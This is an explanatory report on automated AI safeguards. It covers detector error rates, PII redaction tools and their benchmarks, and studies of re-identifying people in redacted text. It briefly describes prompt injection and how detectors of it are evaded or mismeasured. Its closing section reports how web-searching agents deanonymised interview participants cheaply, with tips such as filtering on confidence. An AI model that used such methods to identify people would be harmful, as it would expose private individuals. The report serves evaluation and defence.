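# Automated AI Controls: Removing Sensitive Data, Checking Outputs with Models, Testing for Vulnerabilities and Detecting Unusual Use

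## What are automated AI controls, and what do their error rates mean?

An automated AI control is software that prevents, detects or measures a fault in an AI system without a person examining each case. Organisations that build or deploy generative AI (models that produce text, code or images on request) commonly use four kinds, which remove personal data from text, check what the model produces, test the system for weaknesses, and detect unusual use. Some controls apply fixed rules, such as searching for anything shaped like a phone number. Others are themselves AI models, so organisations have to decide how far to trust one AI system to check another. That decision has to start from how often the checks are wrong, and the usual error figures are easy to misread.

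### Four controls in one deployment

Suppose a company puts a language model behind the chat window on its customer support page. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation, classes a model inside a customer-facing tool as external integration, which needs safeguards against misuse and leaks because outsiders use it at scale. The assistant can also go wrong without an attacker. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and countermeasures from the Fintech Open Source Foundation, gives the example of an assistant that gives one customer a definite answer to a billing question and another customer a vague or conflicting one. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies.

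The four controls act at different points in the life of this assistant:

- Before the company trains a model on old support chats, and again when it stores new ones, redaction software masks, deletes or replaces names, account numbers and other personal data.
- Before release, a testing tool sends the assistant a large number of hostile requests and records how often it misbehaves. This is a vulnerability test, also known as red teaming.
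- During a conversation, a checker examines each answer before the customer sees it. A checker is a model that judges another model's output; the model that wrote the answer is the generator.
- Over days and weeks, monitoring software looks across conversations for patterns, such as one account sending requests far faster than a person could type.

The most obvious reason to automate is volume. If the assistant handles a million conversations a month and each takes a person one minute to read, reading them all takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly a hundred full-time staff. Speed matters too, since a customer in a live chat won't wait for a human reviewer. *1. General controls*, part of a security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also argues that automated oversight scales, while human review is slower and costs more. It warns of approval fatigue, where people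 who must approve many mostly harmless actions stop judging them properly. But OWASP doesn't treat automation as a replacement for people, who bring accountability and knowledge of context. Automated guardrails are also limited in what they can cover, because nobody can specify in advance every behaviour they want or don't want from a model.

A detector can either block or report. FINOS's *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation* describes a blocking control, in which the operator must redact, encode or reject an answer that breaks policy. A reporting control raises an alert and lets the conversation continue. OWASP's *2. Input threats* describes responses ranging from logging alone, through automatic filtering or slowing, to investigation by a person, and ties the choice to confidence in the detection and the potential harm. A vulnerability test instead measures the whole system, which improves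 only when somebody acts on the results.

Whether a control blocks answers or reports them changes who is affected by its mistakes. If a blocking control wrongly flags the answer to an ordinary billing question, the customer gets no answer, while the same error by a reporting control takes up a few minutes of a staff member's time.

### What the control catalogues contain

All four controls are now standard items in published catalogues, which organisations use as checklists when deploying AI. The table compares three of these catalogues: FINOS's *CCC Generative AI Platform Controls*, for financial firms that use cloud services; Google's *Controls*, from its Secure AI Framework; and RAND's *Operate*, a set of tables for AI systems already in service.

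| Control | FINOS | Google | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive data | Sanitisation of ingested data | Training data sanitization | Redaction of sensitive information before processing |
| Checking inputs and outputs | Input filtering; output filtering | Input validation; output validation | Input validation; checks that outputs leak nothing sensitive |
| Testing | Quality control and red teaming | Red teaming | Regular security assessments |
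| Detecting unusual use | Alerts on unusual enumeration activity | Threat detection | Anomaly detection; monitoring for suspicious activity |

The match is looser in the last row. FINOS takes its alert for enumeration (systematically probing a service to list what it contains) from its core controls, so the alert isn't specific to generative AI. RAND names anomaly detection only for AI inside a firm's internal products. For customer-facing products like the support assistant, its nearest entry is regular monitoring and auditing of interactions with the model.

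These entries list what to install but give no figure for how well it must work. FINOS, for instance, requires operators to validate every output for malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content before passing it on. A filter that catches 20% of leaked account numbers and one that catches 99% would both seem to meet that requirement. OWASP notes that monitoring lowers the chance of a successful attack only to the degree that detection is accurate and timely, but operators still have to find out how accurate their own detectors are.

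The US government's version is unfinished. NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through documents called overlays, including one planned for generative assistants. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still describes the overlays as documents NIST will develop. The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the official term for AI.

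### The two-by-two table

Measuring a detector requires the correct label for each case, called the ground truth, which usually comes from human experts or an exact test. Comparing the detector's verdict with that label gives one of four outcomes.

Suppose that in 100 of the support assistant's 1,000,000 monthly conversations, someone tries to extract other customers' data. The company's detector catches 95% of these abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

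| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are all ratios from this table:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the detector finds: 95 out of 100, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone: 989,901 out of 999,900, or 99%. The false positive rate is the remaining 1%.
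- Precision is the share of flags that are real: 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%.
- The base rate is how common the thing is among all cases: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

So more than 99 in every 100 flags are false, from a detector that is right about 95% of abusive conversations and 99% of harmless ones. The reason is that the harmless column is almost ten thousand times larger than the abusive one, and 1% of a huge number swamps 95% of a tiny one. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

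precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so they can stay the same when abuse becomes rarer. Precision uses both columns and falls as the base rate falls. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here because this detector scores 99.0%, while software that never flags anything would score 99.99%.

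Better recall barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 abusive conversations, at the same false positive rate, would still have a precision of only 0.99%. The false positive rate is what matters:

| False positive rate | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 195 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 105 | 90.5% |

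If the false positive rate falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, slightly more than half the flags are still false, but there are far fewer to review. At two minutes per flag, the 1% detector creates about 336 hours of work a month and the 0.01% detector about six and a half. The 1% detector would be a terrible basis for blocking people automatically, but it has some value as a first filter, because abuse is about 94 times more common in the flagged traffic than in the traffic as a whole.

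### Error rates on real traffic

A base rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and accepted some false positives to achieve useful recall. The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI's estimate was 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of weekly users.

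When abuse is rare, its base rate is itself hard to estimate. If the support company counted its detector's flags, it would report about 10,000 abusive conversations a month, a hundred times the true number. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can change its own figures a lot.

This problem is hard to see in test sets, because developers usually fill them with harmful examples. They do so because a random sample of 3,000 conversations from the support assistant would contain, on average, 0.3 abusive ones, too few to measure recall. But precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in service. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, used one test set in which 43.7% of the texts were harmful. On that mix, the support company's detector would have a precision of about 98.7%, against 0.94% on its own traffic. *Baszta* also cautions that detectors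 may rank differently on the two kinds of data.

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran seven safety classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. Precision ranged from 7.8% to 77.7%. Converting the percentages to counts gives 85 flags for the team's own best model, a small Polish one, of which about 66 were real. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a multilingual model, also had about 66 real flags, but out of 581. These may not be the same 66 prompts, since annotators judged each classifier by its own definition of unsafe content, and the team that ran the test also built the winning model. Still, the difference in false alarms is large, at about 19 compared with about 515.

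Annotators labelled only the texts that at least one of the seven classifiers had flagged, so the amount of harmful content that all seven missed is unknown. This leaves the bottom row of the two-by-two table empty, and recall can't be calculated. The published false positive rates, from 0.63% to 17.2%, match false flags divided by all 3,000 prompts, whereas the standard definition divides by only the harmless prompts. The difference is probably small because so few prompts were harmful.

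At the 0.63% false-positive rate, the support company would still get about 6,300 false flags from its million conversations. Precision could not exceed 1.6%, even if the classifier caught every abusive conversation. High precision was much easier to reach on the Polish prompts because at least 2% of them were harmful.

A developer can usually lower a detector's false positive rate by raising the threshold at which it flags, but this also lowers recall. Wróbel and colleagues raised the threshold between two versions of their small model. Precision on user prompts rose from 67.3% to 77.7% and the false positive rate roughly halved. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

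A detector can also catch more attacks by wrongly flagging more harmless material, so a recall figure means very little on its own. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared detectors of malicious prompts, including prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes. One detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Another wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught 8% of injections hidden in outside material. Small choices can change both rates a lot. When the researchers gave a model acting as judge four differently worded instructions, its recall on hidden injections ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

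Proving a very low false positive rate also takes many test conversations. If a detector raises no false flags on *n* harmless conversations, a common rule of thumb is that its true false positive rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, the company would need to test about 30,000 harmless conversations without one false flag.

All of this assumes that the labels are right, but people disagree about many of the things these controls look for. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether model responses in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. For their main test set, Wróbel and colleagues counted a text as harmful in a given category if at least 60% of annotators said so, so a text that 59% of them thought hateful counts as not hateful. They defend this rule as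 a measure of social consensus on a question with no objective answer.

At low base rates, even rare labelling mistakes can severely distort a detector's measured recall. Suppose the support company's labellers recognise all 100 abusive conversations but also mistake one harmless conversation in 1,000 for abuse. They would add about 1,000 wrong labels to the 100 right ones, so a detector that made no errors would appear to have a recall of 9%.

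## How does software find and remove personal data in text?

Finding the personal data is usually the hardest part of redaction. Phone and card numbers follow set formats, but names and addresses often look like ordinary words, and whether a detail is private can depend on the text around it.

### One message, four methods

Suppose a customer writes to the support company's assistant, "This is Grace Bell, the only vet in Ludlow: my card 4111 1111 1111 1111 was charged twice, so ring me on 020 7946 0018." Four kinds of software would typically produce these results, though products vary.

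| Method | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Patterns with checksums | This is Grace Bell, the only vet in Ludlow: my card [CARD] was charged twice, so ring me on [PHONE]. |
| Named-entity recognition | This is [PERSON], the only vet in [PLACE]: my card 4111 1111 1111 1111 was charged twice, so ring me on 020 7946 0018. |
| Token classifier for personal data | This is [PERSON], the only vet in Ludlow: my card [ACCOUNT] was charged twice, so ring me on [PHONE]. |
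| Large language model told to rewrite | A customer says we charged their card twice and would like a call back. |

Pattern matching looks for text in a fixed format, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. A checksum then rules out most numbers that only look like card numbers. Working from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten, while a random sixteen-digit order number passes only one time in ten. Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but names have no fixed format to match. Formats also vary by country. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRvL* that a pattern for American phone numbers doesn't fit British ones.

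Named-entity recognition uses a model to label people, places and organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise "Grace Bell" as a name even though "grace" and "bell" are ordinary English words. Tools often combine it with patterns that find numbers. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, works this way, as Ji, Shen and colleagues explain in *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a similar commercial tool that combines a learned detector with patterns the operator writes. But a name isn't always personal data. Ji and colleagues give the example of "the Newton method", where replacing the name spoils the mathematics.

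A token classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labels each one. Many named-entity models work the same way, but developers train this kind of classifier on examples of personal data, so one model can detect both names and numbers and can learn not to flag public figures. Changing the model's categories requires more training.

A large language model follows written instructions, so an operator can ask it to rewrite the message without the personal data. The rewrite in the table also drops "the only vet in Ludlow", which could identify Grace Bell without her name. But the model might also change the customer's meaning. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs*, an article by two Amazon scientists, describes a more cautious design in which the model only lists the personal items, in their exact wording, and ordinary code locates them in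 the text. Operators can add a category by editing the instructions. When the scientists added definitions and examples for categories such as job titles and crypto-wallet addresses, one open model's F1 on the added categories rose from 12.1% to 73.3%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low if either is low.

### How Privacy Filter works

Privacy Filter is a token classifier that OpenAI (2026) released in April for anyone to download and adapt. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version itself, meaning one with further training for a particular purpose. The filter began as a small language model that predicted the next token. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts words with one that predicts privacy labels, and changed the model so that it uses the text on both sides of each token. The filter then works as follows:

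1. It takes in up to 128,000 tokens and passes them through eight layers. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 50 million for any one token, because each layer sends the token to just four of its 128 sub-networks.
2. In a single pass, it gives every token a score for each of 33 labels. The eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for an item one token long. The remaining label means that the token isn't private.
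3. A decoder chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text, and the operator's own system decides whether to mask, replace or review the items it marks.

The decoder is necessary because the best label for each token on its own can produce nonsense. Suppose "Grace" scores 2.2 as not private and 2.0 as the beginning of a name, while "Bell" scores 3.0 as the end of a name and 1.0 as not private. Taking the top score for each word gives a name that ends without having begun. The decoder forbids such sequences and compares totals for the permitted ones, here 3.2 for leaving both words alone and 5.0 for marking both as a name. In general, it looks for the sequence of labels *y* with the highest value of

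score(*y*) = Σ *s*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ *b*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the model's score for a label on token *t*, and *b* is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. OpenAI also adds terms for the first and last labels. A text of *T* tokens has 33 to the power *T* possible sequences, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm works from left to right and keeps, for each label, only the best sequence so far that ends in it.

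Users adjust the balance between recall and precision through six settings that change *b*. A bonus for starting and continuing redactions makes the filter mask more, which favours recall, while a penalty for the same steps favours precision.

The filter can use less context than its 128,000-token limit suggests. Within a layer, each token uses information from at most 128 tokens on either side. If all eight layers have this limit, a clue more than 1,024 tokens away can't affect a token's scores. OpenAI tested messages that define a code word for an account number and give the number much later, and recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI says this is probably because the training data contained too few such cases.

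### OpenAI's own results

These are the main results from the model card, the technical description that OpenAI published with the filter. The first five rows count tokens.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, before the model-assisted correction | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in program code, corrected | 75.0% | 96.5% |
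| Legal and medical text, before fine-tuning | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| Legal and medical text, after training on a tenth of the set | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Short English examples, clue before the item | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Short English examples, clue after the item | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| Short English examples, no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |

PII-Masking-300k is a set of synthetic texts in six languages with labels for the personal data. When OpenAI reviewed the filter's apparent mistakes, it found that many were errors in the labels. It then had GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, examine items that the filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labelled, and the model judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data. People checked 100 of these and agreed with the model on all of them, so OpenAI left the 10,000 out of the scoring, which raised precision by almost three percentage points. OpenAI also asked the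 model whether labelled items that the filter had missed were really personal data. The model agreed with people only 85% of the time, and OpenAI dropped this second correction.

The human check showed which of the two corrections to trust. But even with 100 agreements out of 100, the error rate could be as high as about 3%, or 300 of the 10,000 items. The reasoning model also examined only disagreements between the filter and the labels, so it could not find personal data that both had missed, and true recall could be lower than 98.1%. A GPT-5-family model had also labelled some of the filter's training data, which makes the filter and GPT-5.4 more likely to share errors.

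Part of the gain from fine-tuning on legal and medical text also comes from learning which details the dataset labels. The dataset, SPY, marks only the details of the person asking the question. Before fine-tuning, the filter therefore lost precision when it masked other people's names, even though many organisations would want those masked. Still, training on just 1% of the dataset raised recall to 87.1%.

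The tests with and without clues, such as the phrase "my home landline number", are more worrying. Without a clue, the filter still found 96.2% of email addresses, but only 31.8% of phone numbers and 21.4% of postal addresses. Even with a clue, it found only 41.4% of postal addresses. Tables often lack such clues, and PrivacyBridge measured an F1 of 0.22 on a PDF bank statement. That is weak evidence, because the test was small and the company makes its own redaction app.

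Results were mostly weaker in other languages. With a clue before the item, recall ranged from 71.5% to 82.1% in eleven languages, compared with 95.6% in English. The size of the gap is unclear, because OpenAI also reports 86.3% for what looks like the same 1,181 English examples. Unusual formats also weakened results. Recall was 63.1% when odd spacing split an item and 67.4% when the writer spelled digits out as words. Precision fell to 27.3% for text in the phonetic alphabet, since words like Charlie and Oscar are also names.

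OpenAI's launch announcement seems to contain an example of over-redaction. The masked version of its sample email hides a product's launch date, although the model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person. The card's August edition, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), presents the filter as one part of a layered system, "not as an anonymization or compliance guarantee".

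### Tests by other researchers

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the filter on 32 datasets without fine-tuning it. The table shows F1 for exact matches, so a name with one word missing counts as wrong. GLiNER is a model that searches for the kinds of item the user specifies.

| Synthetic text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
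| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Financial | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| Medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| Legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio everywhere in this table, but it did much better on the benchmark that OpenAI had used than on anything else. OpenAI reported a higher comparable figure on that benchmark, 0.926, perhaps partly because it had first cleaned the labels with rules. On customer-support messages, the closest match to the support company's traffic, the filter had a recall of 84.1%, so it missed about one item in six. Its precision was 46.2%, so more than half of what it flagged didn't exactly match a labelled item.

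Uppala also measured an F1 of about 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi, and advises against using the filter on non-Latin scripts. OpenAI's tests suggest that the filter works better on these scripts, with a recall of 89.0% in Russian and 85.6% in Arabic. But OpenAI generated its texts specifically to contain personal data, while Uppala used a general named-entity benchmark of encyclopaedic and news writing. That benchmark probably includes many public figures whose names the filter should leave alone, and even in English the F1 was only 0.40. Neither test shows how well the filter would work on real customer messages in these languages.

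A few hundred labelled examples can matter more than the choice of model. XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, outperformed the untuned Privacy Filter after Uppala trained it on about 500 English examples, or on 100 in French, German or Spanish.

The Amazon scientists on HKU SPACE AI Hub were more positive about the filter. The filter scored an F1 of 80.7% across five public datasets, while eight language models, most of them much larger, scored between 74.9% and 83.1%. Amazon sells access to several of those models. The scientists also scored each detector only on the categories it claimed to cover, which made the test easier.

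Garza and colleagues compared several types of model on synthetic texts. Each cell below gives recall, then precision.

| Model | Familiar English data | Spanish | Italian | Outside English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small named-entity model | 98.2% / 90.7% | 88.5% / 40.8% | 91.5% / 30.1% | 73.7% / 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 96.2% / 97.5% | 87.8% / 98.1% | 96.6% / 96.4% | 70.0% / 82.6% |
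| DeepSeek-Q1, fine-tuned | 97.8% / 96.3% | 94.2% / 92.7% | 98.9% / 99.6% | 68.7% / 86.6% |
| GPT-4, shown similar examples | 90.0% / 88.6% | 94.2% / 85.6% | 92.1% / 86.5% | 77.6% / 91.4% |

The small BERT model found slightly more personal data than the larger ones in English text similar to the training data. In Spanish and Italian it masked far too much, while the language models still performed well. But on an outside English dataset, all four models missed between 22% and 31% of the personal data. A high score on texts that resemble the training data therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a tool will work on an organisation's own documents.

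### Hospital records

Most of these tests used synthetic text, but *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 real records from a group of British hospitals. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service did best, with a recall of 95.0% and an F1 of 0.939. When two clinicians labelled records separately, their labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.977, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked a word.

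GPT-4, given ten worked examples, reached an F1 score of 0.898 overall but only 0.672 on one set of X-ray reports. Smaller language models did far worse. Llama-3-8B found 99.0% of the identifying words, but about twelve of every thirteen words it removed were harmless (a precision of 7.7%). Gemma-7b added invented medical history and treatment advice to the records. AnonCAT, a specialised tool, at first found only 23.6% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the local formats of the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. Fine-tuning raised this to 98.7%.

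Azure's recall of 95% still leaves roughly 875 of the records' 17,496 identifying words in place. Of the 6,901 names that Kuo and colleagues counted, only 31 belonged to patients or their relatives, and the rest belonged to healthcare staff. The study is therefore good evidence of how well these tools hide staff names, but it contains too few patients' names to show much about how well they hide those, which matter most.

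### Speed and cost on a training corpus

An organisation cleaning data for model training may have billions of tokens to process. Garza and colleagues measured speeds from 19 tokens a second for GPT-4 to 102 for DeepSeek-Q1. At those speeds, one copy of GPT-4 would need about 20 months to process a billion tokens, and one copy of DeepSeek-Q1 would need about 16 weeks. DeepSeek-Q1 would need about 310 years for a trillion tokens, so an operator would have to run thousands of copies at once. Processing many texts together helps, but these models still have to write out the whole text again to mask a few words.

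The cost can also be high. Ji and colleagues cite GPT-4 prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so rewriting a billion tokens would cost about $90,000. GPT-4 is an old model, and cheaper models can do the job. In their tests on student writing, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini found 95.9% of the personal data at nearly a tenth of the cost of Microsoft's Azure AI Language service.

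Privacy Filter should need less computation than a model that rewrites text, because it only labels existing text. However, there is little evidence on its speed. OpenAI describes it as suited to high-throughput work, but the only timing in the model card is 65 milliseconds for one short sentence. PrivacyBridge measured a median of 3.2 seconds for Privacy Filter on an ordinary processor, against 0.16 seconds for Presidio with a BERT model. If those times were typical, a million documents would take about 37 days with Privacy Filter and 44 hours with Presidio.

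### What replaces the personal data

Once the software has found "Grace Bell", it can treat her name in several ways:

- Masking puts a label in its place, as in "This is [PERSON]".
- Deletion removes it and leaves a gap.
- A consistent pseudonym, such as PERSON-1, stands for her wherever she appears, and the next person becomes PERSON-2.
- A realistic substitute turns her into, say, Ellen Marsh.

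When a text mentions several people, plain masking and deletion leave readers unable to tell which gaps refer to the same person. Giving each person a consistent pseudonym avoids this. An operator who keeps a list matching pseudonyms to names can also restore the names later, but must then protect the list.

Realistic substitutes help when detection fails, because a reader can't easily tell a real name that the software missed from the invented ones around it. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment in which expert annotators searched two collections for missed items. The annotators found only 26.8% of the real leaks, and 62.8% of the items they picked out weren't leaks. So the protection is substantial but incomplete. False alarms also do more harm with this method than with masking, because a wrongly replaced word becomes a believable error, whereas a wrong mask is visible.

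Any of these treatments can make text less useful. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five older language models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, both in the original wording and with numbered pseudonyms in place of names. They put the original names back into the answers before scoring them. The models' average scores fell by 2.3 to 6.9 percentage points with pseudonyms. More than half of each drop came from a single benchmark, in which models answer questions from supplied documents, as many support assistants do. GPT-4o mini's score on it fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, four of the five models improved. The researchers suspect that names had been prompting false associations.

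The kind of replacement also affected the score. On stories that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with pseudonyms, 0.58 with general labels such as "city", and 0.52 with the same mask for every item. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers couldn't restore names from the labels or masks. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help.

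Removing personal data alone would probably cause smaller losses than these, because the tool that Deußer and colleagues used also replaced much else. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced the Earth and the Sun with numbered place labels, and the model then chose the wrong answer. In an economics question, it hid the two exchange rates that the model had to compare. The researchers had optimised the tool for high recall, which tends to produce more replacements of this kind.

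## Can people still be identified after automated redaction?

A recall of 98% sounds close to perfect. But a single surviving detail can identify someone, and most documents contain many details. If a tool finds each identifier with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, the chance that a text with *n* identifiers keeps at least one of them is

1 − *r*ⁿ

With a recall of 98% and 20 identifiers, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

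| Recall | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 50 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

The recall in the first row is roughly what Azure's service reached on British hospital records. A tool would need a recall of 99.95% to reduce the leak rate for texts with 20 identifiers to 1%.

Real misses tend to cluster. A tool that doesn't recognise a hospital's internal phone extensions will miss all of them, often several in one record. With the 98% tool, the share of documents that leak could be as low as 2%, if it missed everything in those documents and nothing elsewhere, or as high as 40%, if no two misses fell in the same document. So 33% is towards the pessimistic end, but finding the real figure requires scoring whole documents. *Privasis* (2026), which trains small models to redact text, does this by counting a record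 as a success only if none of the targeted details leaks.

### Which details survive

Recall also counts every identifier equally, so a tool that masks someone's gender but leaves their date of birth has the same recall as one that masks the date of birth but leaves the gender. Yet knowing that someone in the United States is a woman leaves about 170 million candidates, while knowing their exact date of birth leaves roughly 12,000. Combining identifiers narrows the candidates much further. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans.

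Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, therefore measured the risk of re-identification directly. Their benchmark works in four steps:

1. They sample a person's record from US census microdata and choose five indirect identifiers, such as state, date of birth and occupation. They keep the record only if those five details would pick out the right person with a probability above 90%.
2. They add one invented direct identifier, such as a name or a phone number.
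3. GPT-4.1 writes a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation around these details. It states them plainly, writes them in an unusual form, or only implies them. Direct identifiers are never merely implied.
4. After a tool has redacted the text, GPT-4.1 tries to guess each detail. A correct guess at a direct identifier counts as re-identification. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates the chance that the correctly guessed details pick out the right person from the whole US population, and anything above 20% counts.

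The 20% threshold equals the chance of picking the right person at random from a group of five, the minimum group size in some health-data standards. It is fairly lenient. Krčo and colleagues mention a stricter United Nations guideline of 5%.

The table shows the share of people re-identified.

| Treatment | Plainly stated | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
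| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Iterative anonymiser, exact list of details | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative anonymiser, generic list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

When the text stated details plainly, the tools usually caught the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. The tools missed many more direct identifiers when these were written in unusual forms, such as odd formatting or slang, especially if the tools were based on named-entity recognition. The tools barely helped when details were implied. Two of the twelve scored worse than no redaction, but this is probably noise, since a result based on 100 profiles has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

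Azure's low figures came partly from deleting a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 removed details more precisely but needed more computing power. In a smaller comparison using plainly stated details, Presidio's re-identification rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while the rates for Azure and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

The iterative anonymiser uses a model to guess personal details from a text, then rewrites the text to defeat those guesses, over several rounds. It did extremely well when the researchers told it which kinds of detail to remove. But an organisation redacting real documents doesn't know the exact list in advance, and with Presidio's standard list the anonymiser did worse than a single pass by GPT-4.1. The 2% result may also make the anonymiser look better than it is, because GPT-4.1 was the attacker in the final test and the text had already been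 rewritten, by GPT-4.1 itself, to defeat GPT-4.1's guesses.

The benchmark offers a rough check on the leak-per-document formula. TEM, a tool that replaces words with randomly chosen similar ones, missed 33% of direct identifiers when each text contained one. For texts with five, the formula predicts that 86% of people would be re-identified, and 94% were.

Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to single out, so these rates do not represent ordinary documents. On the other hand, their attacker could not search the web.

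### Agents that search the web

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists in the collection who discussed published work. Li matched six of them to specific publications using an agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search over several steps. Some of these publications were theses, which have a single author. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

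Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody has confirmed these matches with the participants, so the true number could be higher or lower. Still, 3.4% is a better guide to the risk across a whole collection than results from people chosen because they looked identifiable.

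Tests with known answers give much higher rates, partly because the people in them are easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the names and links. Their agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers note that people who link to their LinkedIn page haven't tried to hide, so most anonymous users would be harder to find.

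Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best agent set-ups each identified 47–48% of these people. Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person. Presidio, an automated redaction tool, lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases with few names to mask, such as a job description alongside a project and a period of years.

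An attacker can use the agents' ratings of their own confidence to filter answers instead of checking each one by hand. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

Instructing the agent not to identify anyone lowered its average success rate at identifying people to 21.6%, the lowest of any defence tested. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it. The instruction also only helps if the person running the agent chooses to include it, and an attacker would leave it out.

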